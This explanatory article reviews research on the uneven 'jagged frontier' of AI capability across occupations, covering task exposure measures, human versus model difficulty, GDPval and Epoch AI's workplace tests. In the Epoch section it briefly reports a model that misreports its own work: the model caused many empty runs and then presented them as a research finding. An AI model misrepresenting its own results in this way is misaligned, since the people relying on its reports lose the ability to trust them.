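# The jagged frontier of AI capability across occupations: what exposure measures show about task difficulty, pay and jobs

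## Tasks, occupations and the jagged frontier

The jagged frontier of AI capability is the uneven boundary between the tasks AI does well and the tasks it does badly. It is called "jagged" because two tasks that a person finds equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it. Economists study it to learn which occupations AI will change, and whether the people in them will lose work or get more of it done. Most of the research concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought these models into everyday office work, and within a year researchers were scoring hundreds of occupations by how much of their work a model could do. Researchers still disagree about how uneven the boundary is and what it means for pay and employment.

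### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Machines rarely take over a whole occupation at once. A cash machine does much of what a bank teller used to do, but not all of it. Economists therefore treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a single piece of work such as drafting a contract clause, and ask whether a machine could do each one. Much later work follows the form that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave this approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*.

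Autor and colleagues sorted tasks by whether anyone can write down the rules for doing them. A task is "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit instructions, as when a computer monitors the temperature of a steel finishing line or adds up a ledger. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check were nonroutine in 2003, because people did these things easily without being able to explain how. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones. In legal research, for example, a computer could search a bibliography, and the lawyer who then read the cases did better work.

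To test the idea, they matched descriptions of American jobs with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people, and the change was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. Almost half of the resulting shift in demand towards college graduates came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

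The usual source for what American workers do is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It profiles 923 occupations in detail. Its current release, O*NET 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements, about twenty per occupation, with ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it. The frequency ratings do not measure hours, so a researcher estimating what share of a job AI could do has to decide how to weight the tasks. The profiles also vary in age. The database changes every quarter, but the latest release brought new task ratings for only 205 occupations.

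### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

Paralegals, for example, assist lawyers, and O*NET OnLine lists fourteen tasks for them in its entry *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. Several consist almost entirely of reading and writing, such as preparing affidavits, researching statutes and decisions, and summarising case records. Others involve dealing with people or objects, such as meeting clients, organising exhibits for trial and appraising property for an estate. In 2024 the United States had 376,200 paralegals, and their median pay was $61,010 a year.

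Suppose that one of them works a forty-hour week and spends ten hours summarising records, ten drafting documents, six doing legal research, six in meetings and eight on filing, exhibits and calendars. These hours are invented to help distinguish four terms.

*Exposure* is the extent to which AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks. If AI could at least help with the summaries, the drafting and the research, then 26 of the 40 hours, or 65 percent of the week, are exposed. This is a measure of what is possible, so it would be the same if the law firm had never bought AI software. Researchers call exposure *rated* when people or an AI model judge the tasks from their descriptions, and *observed* when the measure draws partly on records of what people use AI for.

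*Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a person. For example, a law firm sends case records to an AI system, and a lawyer reads the summary without involving a paralegal. *Augmentation* means that AI helps a person who still does the task. In this case, the paralegal asks for a draft summary, checks the dates and names against the records, and corrects it. The software may be the same in both cases, but the firm organises the work differently.

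*Displacement* is a fall in employment or hiring because AI does the work, and it depends on much besides the software. If AI cuts each paralegal's weekly time on summaries from ten hours to four, including checking, a firm with five paralegals saves 30 of its 200 paralegal hours, or three quarters of one job. The task is equally exposed whatever happens next. If the firm has the same number of cases as before, it may leave the next vacancy unfilled, which is displacement even though nobody was dismissed. If quicker or cheaper service brings in about 18 percent more cases, all five paralegals are fully busy again. Or the firm may keep its caseload and have the paralegals spend the saved time on clients.

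Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, contrast two cases of automation. Automatic telephone exchanges did nearly everything that telephone operators did, and demand for operators fell sharply. Software that fills in expense reports for academic economists removes a small part of their work and leaves them more time for the rest, so it may not reduce demand for economists. A paralegal's fourteen tasks put the occupation somewhere between the two. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in the number of paralegals between 2024 and 2034. The projection could prove wrong, but it would be surprising if a large share of exposed hours translated directly into lost jobs.

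Exposure scores also leave out much of what decides whether a firm adopts AI. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main measures and concluded that they assess whether a task can feasibly be automated but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that affect how likely automation is and how quickly it would happen. For instance, a law firm might refuse to send confidential files to an outside service. The review also found it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for exposed workers.

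### Where the phrase "jagged frontier" comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a Harvard Business School working paper issued in September 2023. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, improved the work of Boston Consulting Group consultants on one set of tasks and made it worse on another. They suggested that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as difficult, and that both kinds can turn up in the same piece of work. Their examples included generating ideas, which was surprisingly easy for AI, and basic arithmetic, which was surprisingly hard for some models.

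*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a drawing in the version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026. A dashed line joins tasks that knowledge workers see as roughly equal in difficulty, and the frontier cuts back and forth across it, so some of these tasks lie inside the frontier and others outside. The drawing, which ChatGPT made from the authors' prompts, is a sketch of the concept and plots no data.

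The term "jagged frontier" has two senses. It can mean the line between tasks AI can and cannot do, or the line between tasks where AI's help improves a person's work and tasks where it makes the work worse. The same task can fall on different sides of these two lines. A model that gets one date wrong in a case summary fails the task if nobody checks it, but it may still save time for a paralegal who spots the mistake. A model that writes a persuasive but mistaken analysis can mislead a worker who would have reached the right answer alone. Studies that grade AI output by itself are evidence about the first line, and experiments with workers are evidence about the second.

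Professionals cannot easily see where the boundary lies. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that language models have abilities their makers did not set out to give them, and that these abilities grow quickly. Models are also useful to knowledge workers straight away, so people use them before learning their weaknesses. When a model fails, its answer usually looks as plausible as a correct one. Developers offer little guidance on how best to use models, and people learn by trial and error and by sharing tips online. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the danger as the lack of any obvious signal showing professionals which side of the boundary a task is on.

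This study has two limits. First, the researchers ran the experiment in the spring of 2023, and the frontier has moved since then, so basic arithmetic is no longer a fair example of what leading models get wrong. Second, the researchers and senior consultants chose the task on which using AI hurt performance because they expected it to lie outside the frontier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such tasks exist in consulting, but it doesn't show how common they are there, let alone across the 923 occupations that O*NET describes.

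### Two expectations to test

One might expect AI to master easy tasks before hard ones, as a trainee does. If so, AI's success rate, the share of its outputs that judges accept under a stated standard, should fall steadily as tasks get harder for people. Researchers often use task duration, the time a competent person needs, as a stand-in for difficulty. On this view, AI should be able to do ten-minute tasks reliably well before it can do ten-hour tasks reliably.

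The jagged frontier suggests that AI's success varies widely among tasks that take people the same time and effort. This can be true even if AI does better on short tasks on average, because it could still fail at many of them. If human difficulty accounts for most of the variation in AI's success, "jagged" is a poor description. If it accounts for little, a worker's sense of what is hard is a bad guide to what AI can be trusted with.

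A second common expectation, based on the history of earlier machines, is that low-paid work is most at risk. Liu and colleagues have traced that history further back than most. They took the text of American patents since 1836 and used a language model to list the tasks in each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They counted a task as exposed to a patent when the two descriptions were unusually close in meaning, then compared exposure with employment growth. Employment in an occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed on average grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the decade. The measure does not always distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them. For example, it links a patent for a calculating machine to the accountants who prepare financial statements, but such a machine could well have made accountants more useful.

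From 1910 to 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of occupations grew about 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated fifth, and technology accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Employment growth did not follow pay as neatly. Manual jobs in the middle of the pay scale, in production, transport and construction, fell behind most clearly. Relative to these jobs, employment grew by 2.1 percent a year in highly skilled occupations and by 1.7 percent a year in low-skill services, which pay less. Technology explains a little under half of the first shift and about half of the second. Economists call this decline of the middle "polarisation", and Liu and colleagues find signs of it well before 1980, when many accounts begin.

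The claim that low-paid work is most at risk is only partly true even of the past, though it fits recent years somewhat better. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report that the American labour market has stopped polarising, with employment declining in low-paid and middle-paid occupations and growing in highly paid ones. They also report that retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping.

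The historical pattern came from the kinds of task machines could do, not from wages. For most of the twentieth century, new technology was good at manual tasks, and in Liu and colleagues' data the exposure of manual tasks went with falling employment throughout. The exposure of cognitive tasks went with rising employment between 1910 and 1970, but with falling employment between 1960 and 2020, as computers spread. If risk depends on which tasks a machine can do, a machine that reads, writes and analyses should affect people further up the pay scale. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the exposure scores they compared tend to rise with wages.

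Liu and colleagues' model predicts that this could partly reverse the old trend over the next decade, with demand for the most educated occupations falling by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated. Demand falls by 0.59 percent a year for managers and by 0.85 percent for clerical and technical workers, both relative to middle-wage occupations. Because these figures are relative, they don't show whether total employment will rise or fall. The model also excludes new kinds of task that AI might create.

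The forecast about pay also assumes that AI will master easy tasks before hard ones. In the main version of the model, AI can do every cognitive task that takes less than a year of preparation, has half as much effect on tasks that take one to five years, and has no effect on the rest. If the frontier is jagged, this rule will misclassify many tasks. Liu and colleagues also ran the model with exposure scores that other researchers had made by rating tasks one at a time. The direction of the forecast stayed the same, but the relative fall in demand for the most educated occupations nearly doubled, to 1.21 percent a year.

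## What people find hard and what AI finds hard

The forecast by Liu and colleagues ordered cognitive tasks by the years of preparation people need for them. This order makes sense for people, because tasks that need longer preparation usually require more learning. It makes sense for AI only if tasks are hard for models for the same reasons, but models acquire their skills differently. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and its developers then train it further on tasks with results they can score. It never handles objects as a child does, and it doesn't pick up the habits of a particular office by working there. A task can therefore be hard for a person and easy for a model, or the reverse. Researchers have offered several explanations, each of which accounts for some occupational tasks but not others.

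### Skills that leave a record

The simplest explanation is that models are good at tasks for which people have recorded a lot of examples. Lawyers have written many affidavits, so a model can draft one competently.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful, and that its remaining weaknesses lie in abilities that shape what people do but leave little trace in what they produce, such as noticing one's own mistakes. Published code, for example, preserves the finished program but rarely the moment when its writer noticed a mistake. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code, including a board with draggable pieces, but often set up positions that the rules of chess don't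 allow. One coding system failed repeatedly without trying a chess library that it had already loaded and could have used to check the positions. A novice programmer would find it hard to make the pieces draggable, but would at least check that the endgames worked.

The evidence for this account is indirect. The largest brain-imaging datasets concentrate on vision and language, which Mineault and colleagues count among the abilities AI has mastered, and the tests that leading developers publish seldom cover the abilities it lacks. This pattern fits the account, but nobody has yet assembled the data that would show whether models improve once they can learn directly from those missing abilities.

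AI may also be able to learn some jobs that leave little written record. Power plant operators, for example, mostly watch instruments and adjust controls. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates this job as much easier for AI to learn than its low exposure to language models would suggest, because a computer can simulate the plant and check the outcome.

### Results that a computer can check

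Their rating reflects how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when scoring is quick, cheap and reliable. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei bases the law on the history of the field, not on a measured relationship.

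Tomei and Klein Teeselink applied the same reasoning to 17,951 O*NET tasks. An AI model gave a zero to every task that needs a physical body and rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including whether a computer can check the result, whether the setting is easy to simulate, and how soon feedback arrives. Each task's score is the average of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Payroll and timekeeping clerks scored 75 and tax preparers 71, since a program can check much of their work against records and rules. Musicians and chief executives ranked low, since listeners disagree about what makes a performance good and a company's results may take years to reflect a decision.

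These scores are predictions of what AI could learn, and nobody trained a model to test them. Two other AI models gave nearly the same occupational scores (correlations of about 0.97), but this shows only that the ratings are stable.

Checkability also doesn't explain why models still miscount things in pictures. A stock clerk's count of the boxes on a shelf has one right answer, and a program can instantly compare a model's count with it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that object counting was among the categories where current models were least accurate.

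### Context that nobody wrote down

People cannot put some of their skills into words. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. It applied to many of the tasks that Autor and colleagues called nonroutine, such as reading the handwriting on a check. Machine learning has weakened the paradox, because a program can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. According to Mineault and colleagues, handwriting recognition took close to twenty years to go from the first standard tests to human-level performance.

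Tasks can also be hard for AI when they depend on information that nobody has written down. Suppose a chief executive has to answer a letter from an unhappy supplier. The right reply may depend on a promise that somebody made over dinner and on which suppliers the company can't do without, and no document records either. Tomei and Klein Teeselink allowed for this by having the AI model rate each task in the context of its occupation. Drafting correspondence is routine for a legal secretary, who often works from templates, but it involves high-stakes strategy for a chief executive. The executive can give the AI some of the background in the instructions, but would struggle to put the rest into words.

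### Perception and movement

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. One explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so nearly everyone does them well and effortlessly. Mathematics and programming are recent, so people find them hard and differ greatly in how well they do them.

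*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used that spread in human performance as a stand-in for how recently a skill evolved. An AI model rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on the spread, the amount of data available, the need for unspoken knowledge, and how much better the brain's design suits the task than a neural network's does. Management, science and engineering jobs came out as the most automatable, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. The index applies Moravec's paradox to the labour market but doesn't test it, because no AI system attempted the tasks.

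The paradox explains why dishwashing is hard to automate although almost anyone can learn it in a day. Work that needs a body is also common, making up 43.9 percent of the tasks that Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored. But the paradox doesn't fit an immigration officer's task of comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph. People recognise faces from infancy, and evolution has had a long time to refine the ability, yet Mineault and colleagues list face recognition among the things that AI does very well.

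In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will turn out to be easy for AI. He thinks it reflects what AI researchers consider worth working on. This is a reasonable objection, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list, attract little research, and so do tasks that are far beyond both. People remember the examples where the two differ. A fair test would need tasks that weren't chosen for how well people or machines do them.

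### Why pay is a poor guide to machine difficulty

Wages depend on how much employers want a skill and how few people can supply it, but much of what makes a skill scarce among people doesn't limit AI. Lawyers spend years in training, which limits their number, whereas a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as the available computers allow. Licensing limits the supply of lawyers further, because bar exams keep out some people who could draft a sound contract clause. The law may also require a qualified person to sign, which may keep AI from replacing the lawyer but doesn't make the clause harder to draft. Most adults can clear a restaurant table, so restaurants can hire for the job at low wages, but building a robot that clears tables in a crowded room is far harder than building software that drafts a letter.

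If the evolutionary explanation is right, the skills in which people differ greatly are recent ones that should be easier for machines. These skills also tend to pay well because few people excel at them, so higher pay could go with easier automation. In Schaal's ratings, exposure does rise with wages, but so does the need for unspoken knowledge, which should make a job harder to automate. A high wage can therefore reflect either a skill that machines learn easily or experience that they can't acquire. Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between salary and their scores after allowing for seniority. Pay may also change if AI makes a scarce skill common, so today's wages are an uncertain guide to future ones.

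### The same items for people and models

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on short questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions without calculators or other tools. These people were least accurate on questions about mathematics and following rules, at 76 percent, and most accurate on questions about images, at 84 percent. The models were most accurate on mathematics and rules, at 98 percent, and least accurate on images, at 83 percent.

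Across 19 narrower categories, the Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. This statistic ranges from 1, when two rankings have the same order, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 means no relationship. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

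The way the researchers chose the questions could have produced some of this reversal. They drew their categories from AI failures that people had shared on social media, wrote new questions, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd. Models are strong on text, so a text question that one of them gets wrong is probably fiddly, and fiddly questions also trip up people working with pen and paper. A model can get an image question wrong that a person finds effortless. This selection could therefore lower human scores in the categories where models are strong, creating a negative correlation that wouldn't appear in everyday questions.

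The comparison also used two different sets of questions. The human scores cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model scores cover the 136 that passed later checks, one of which required at least three of the four people to have answered correctly. This difference probably didn't cause the reversal, because the five models that the researchers used to select questions show the same order on all 315. The reversal also isn't limited to those five, since 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The filter itself still affects the comparison, though. There are also only 19 categories, some with as few as five questions, so by the usual approximation the correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.85.

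The test is good evidence that strong models sometimes miss simple questions about images that people find easy. More reasoning doesn't help much with these. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of question groups it answered correctly on every attempt fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and rules but by only 3 points in vision. The test is weak evidence about how common such failures are, and the best models now make few of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8 percent of the time on a single attempt.

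*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares human-based measures of difficulty with difficulty for AI on several existing sets of test questions. It estimates difficulty for AI using item response theory, a method based on the pattern of which models answer each question correctly. On most of the sets, this estimate had little or no correlation with the human-based measures, and on one of them, MMLU-Pro, some of the correlations were negative. The weak or absent correlation appeared across a wider range of questions than the negative one, so it is probably the better guide to test questions in general.

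Other studies have found that people and models struggle with the same items. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) built 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to a single word. The clues for *advocaat*, for example, are a football coach, a drink like eggnog and a profession. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 31 percent of the puzzles that none of the three solved, 50 percent of those that one solved, 69 percent of those that two solved and 79 percent of those that all three solved. Common words were easier answers for both people and models, which fits the explanation from written records. But the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people had solved. Its accuracy still rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle, but human failure no longer predicted the model's failure well.

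The agreement was weaker in a study of the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters and must use one of them every time. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared the results of 10,000 players per puzzle with those of three families of models. The models more often missed the words that more players missed, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42, so the human ranking accounts for at most about 18 percent of the variation in the models' ranking. More than eight in ten players found "data", for example, but the models nearly always missed it. These were small models from 2025, and the players could use hints, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems.

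Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, measured effort instead of accuracy. In the experiment, 1,854 people each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models that write out their reasoning before answering judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31 percent longer to decide and the models wrote between 51 and 306 percent more reasoning. The correlation between a person's time and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of offensive language.

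Averaging removes much of the noise in individual response times, so the higher figures are good evidence that a close choice takes more effort from both people and models, but not that a model will struggle with the particular case a moderator finds hard. The task also has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people and models make the same mistakes.

Models and people also tend to misread the same kinds of sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven difficult structures by how often people and models misunderstood them. The open-weight (publicly downloadable) model closest to people had a correlation of 0.857 with them. The main difference was in garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which at first mislead the reader. These were harder for models than the other structures.

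Most of this agreement comes from comparing items within one kind of task, such as one word puzzle with another or one pair of posts with another. What makes one item harder than another, such as a rare word or a close call, tends to affect people and models alike. Kelly and colleagues found the reversal when comparing different kinds of task, such as logic and counting. This isn't a firm rule, because *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* shows weak relationships even within single sets of questions. But the distinction matters for occupations, which mix many kinds of task. A paralegal may be right that a model will do worse on the more tangled of two case files, but the model's success at legal research doesn't mean it can be trusted to count the exhibits in a photograph.

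### From test items to jobs

Short test items are useful because people and models face exactly the same question, usually with a clear right answer. A failure at counting points to a weakness that could matter in any job that involves counting. But the items can't show how much of a job AI is unable to do. Most questions in *Humanity's First Exam* took people a minute or two, and everything they needed was on the screen. At work, much of the difficulty is in finding the right file or working out what a client really wants. The people who took these tests were also not doing their own jobs. A bookkeeper who reconciles accounts every day will find different things hard from a volunteer who tries it once.

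Real files also contain a lot of material that is irrelevant to the question. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to each of sixty graduate-level economics problems, and the accuracy of 38 models fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. The models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals, so their difficulty ratings are not a reliable guide either. Akimitsu did not test people on the problems, and they might have been misled too.

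Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, propose a way to relate AI test results to jobs by describing AI systems and workplace activities in terms of the same mental abilities, such as language, factual memory and planning. Two AI models rated 19,535 questions from existing tests on how much of each ability they demand. A statistical model then estimated each AI system's abilities from the demands of the questions it got right. Separately, 410 workers in six fields each chose the five activities that mattered most in their job and divided 100 points among the abilities that each activity needs.

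A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by the workers' points. On the study's logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged 5.6 for factual memory and 2.0 for planning. If the weights for an activity are 70 percent factual memory and 30 percent planning, its score is 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 2.0, or about 4.5. With the weights reversed, the score is about 3.1.

All six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and their uses. Their strength in social understanding seems to conflict with the argument of Mineault and colleagues, who list social reasoning among the abilities that AI lacks. But most of the test questions were text, and a model can do well on written questions about people because it has seen many like them,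 so the score may overstate its skill with actual colleagues and customers.

The workers' answers were also similar. Planning, memory and language mattered in nearly every activity, so the method distinguished between AI systems better than between activities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The method is therefore more useful for choosing a system than for finding out which parts of a job to hand over to AI.

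The scores are comparative and do not give the chance that a system will succeed. They reflect how important an ability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity needs. If counting gets only a small share of the points, a system that counts badly can still score well, even if a wrong count ruins the work. Prunty and colleagues have not yet profiled human workers in the same way, so the method cannot yet show whether a person or a system is better suited to a task. They also acknowledge that workers describe what a task demands of a person, and AI may do the task by other means. More data on workers would not solve this problem. For example, programmers rely heavily on planning, but a model may produce working code by matching patterns it has seen before.

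## Blind comparisons of AI output with professional work

A more direct way to learn whether AI can do a task is to have it do the task, then ask a professional in that field to compare the result with a person's work without knowing which is which. The judge sees only the output, so it doesn't matter whether the AI worked as a person would. The best-known test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product because OpenAI drew the tasks from the industries that contribute most to it.

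### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP, and are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. An AI model labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, after weighting, were digital. Because occupations were chosen by total wages rather than pay per person, the list includes order clerks, concierges and counter clerks as well as lawyers and financial managers.

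Professionals from these occupations then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and fewer than one applicant in ten was accepted. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work the professional produced in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF guide to the club's reservations. Other professionals reviewed each task several times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the published scores come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. The tasks in the subset took a professional about seven hours on average.

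An expert from the same occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per model on each task. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work better than the professional's (a win) or as good (a tie). A second professional of equal skill would score at least 50 percent, and somewhat more if ties were common.

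The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their agreement was 71 percent, counting a tie from one expert and a win from another as half an agreement.

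### What the scores mean

In September 2025 the best of seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. The standard GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent but won outright only half the time. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the top score has probably risen further.

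When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the work that GPT-5 had lost with, the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23 percent of cases, the second expert thought the model's work was better. About 29 percent of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3 percent in the catastrophic category, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so no more than about 18 percent of everything it produced was unfit for use, and around 2 percent was catastrophic. A law firm might accept the 18 percent if somebody checks the work, but it would worry more about the 2 percent.

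Checking takes time, and it changes the economics a great deal. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) put the models at roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, counting only the time and cost of running the model. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out a more realistic case, in which a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

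*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for the review, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the professional needs alone. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The model was 90 times faster than the professional, but using it made the professional only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, the professional would have done better to ignore the model.

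By the same formula, a win rate of 74 percent would reduce the time to about 219 minutes, half of it spent reviewing. The formula is pessimistic because a professional who dislikes a draft can often repair it instead of starting again. But it is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result and leaves out the harm from catastrophic ones.

### Differences between occupations and between file formats

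In some GDPval occupations every model had a low win rate, while in others several models came close to the professionals. The strongest models were nearest to parity in the government, retail trade and wholesale trade sectors. These results have no obvious relationship to pay. The wholesale occupations include sales managers and order clerks, and the retail ones include pharmacists and supervisors of shop staff, so both sectors have well-paid and modestly paid work.

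A finer ranking, by individual occupation, would rest on only five tasks each. If a model always won one of those tasks instead of always losing it, the occupation's score would rise by 20 points. Agreement between models adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same five tasks, and a few awkward ones would lower every model's score. The 220 tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations, or 14 percent. Workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of O*NET tasks give broader coverage, though workers judge the output by a different standard.

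Scores also varied by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models on every kind of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's advantage was largely in slide layout and document formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A model that lays out slides badly will score poorly in occupations whose tasks call for slides, even if it understands the work. But a gap in scores between two formats doesn't show that the format caused it, because plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work from slide tasks.

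Patwardhan and colleagues isolated the effect of presentation by giving GPT-5 a general prompt, with nothing about any occupation, that told it to turn its documents into images, look at them and correct what was wrong. They also let it produce four versions and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. Stray black squares had appeared in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made, and they were gone after the change. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the prompt raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. Increasing the amount of reasoning raised it by up to 6.1 points.

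Part of a GDPval score therefore measures general skill in handling office files, which a developer can improve without teaching the model anything about law or nursing. The experts' written reasons are consistent with this, since they mentioned broken formatting in about 5 percent of GPT-5's outputs and factual errors in about 2 percent. Good formatting may also have led some graders to check the content less carefully than they should have. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how far the graders judged as a paying customer would and how far they relied on appearance.

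### Work to an employer's standard

In GDPval, a model only has to match one other piece of work, but an employer usually wants work that meets all the requirements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models against that standard on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result on the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

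The two leading models of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, crammed in too much information, where Epoch's own designer drew a simple chart. In general the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than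 on work where they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples.

The November round used newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings.

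"None on any task" is less conclusive than it sounds, because Epoch removed the basic chart task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will tend to show AI failing at what remains. Epoch is also a single small research organisation, and its 11 tasks can't represent office work in general. But its results add something that GDPval leaves open, which is that work can be two-thirds or four-fifths right and still need a person to find and fix the errors, so it saves less time than one would expect from the score.

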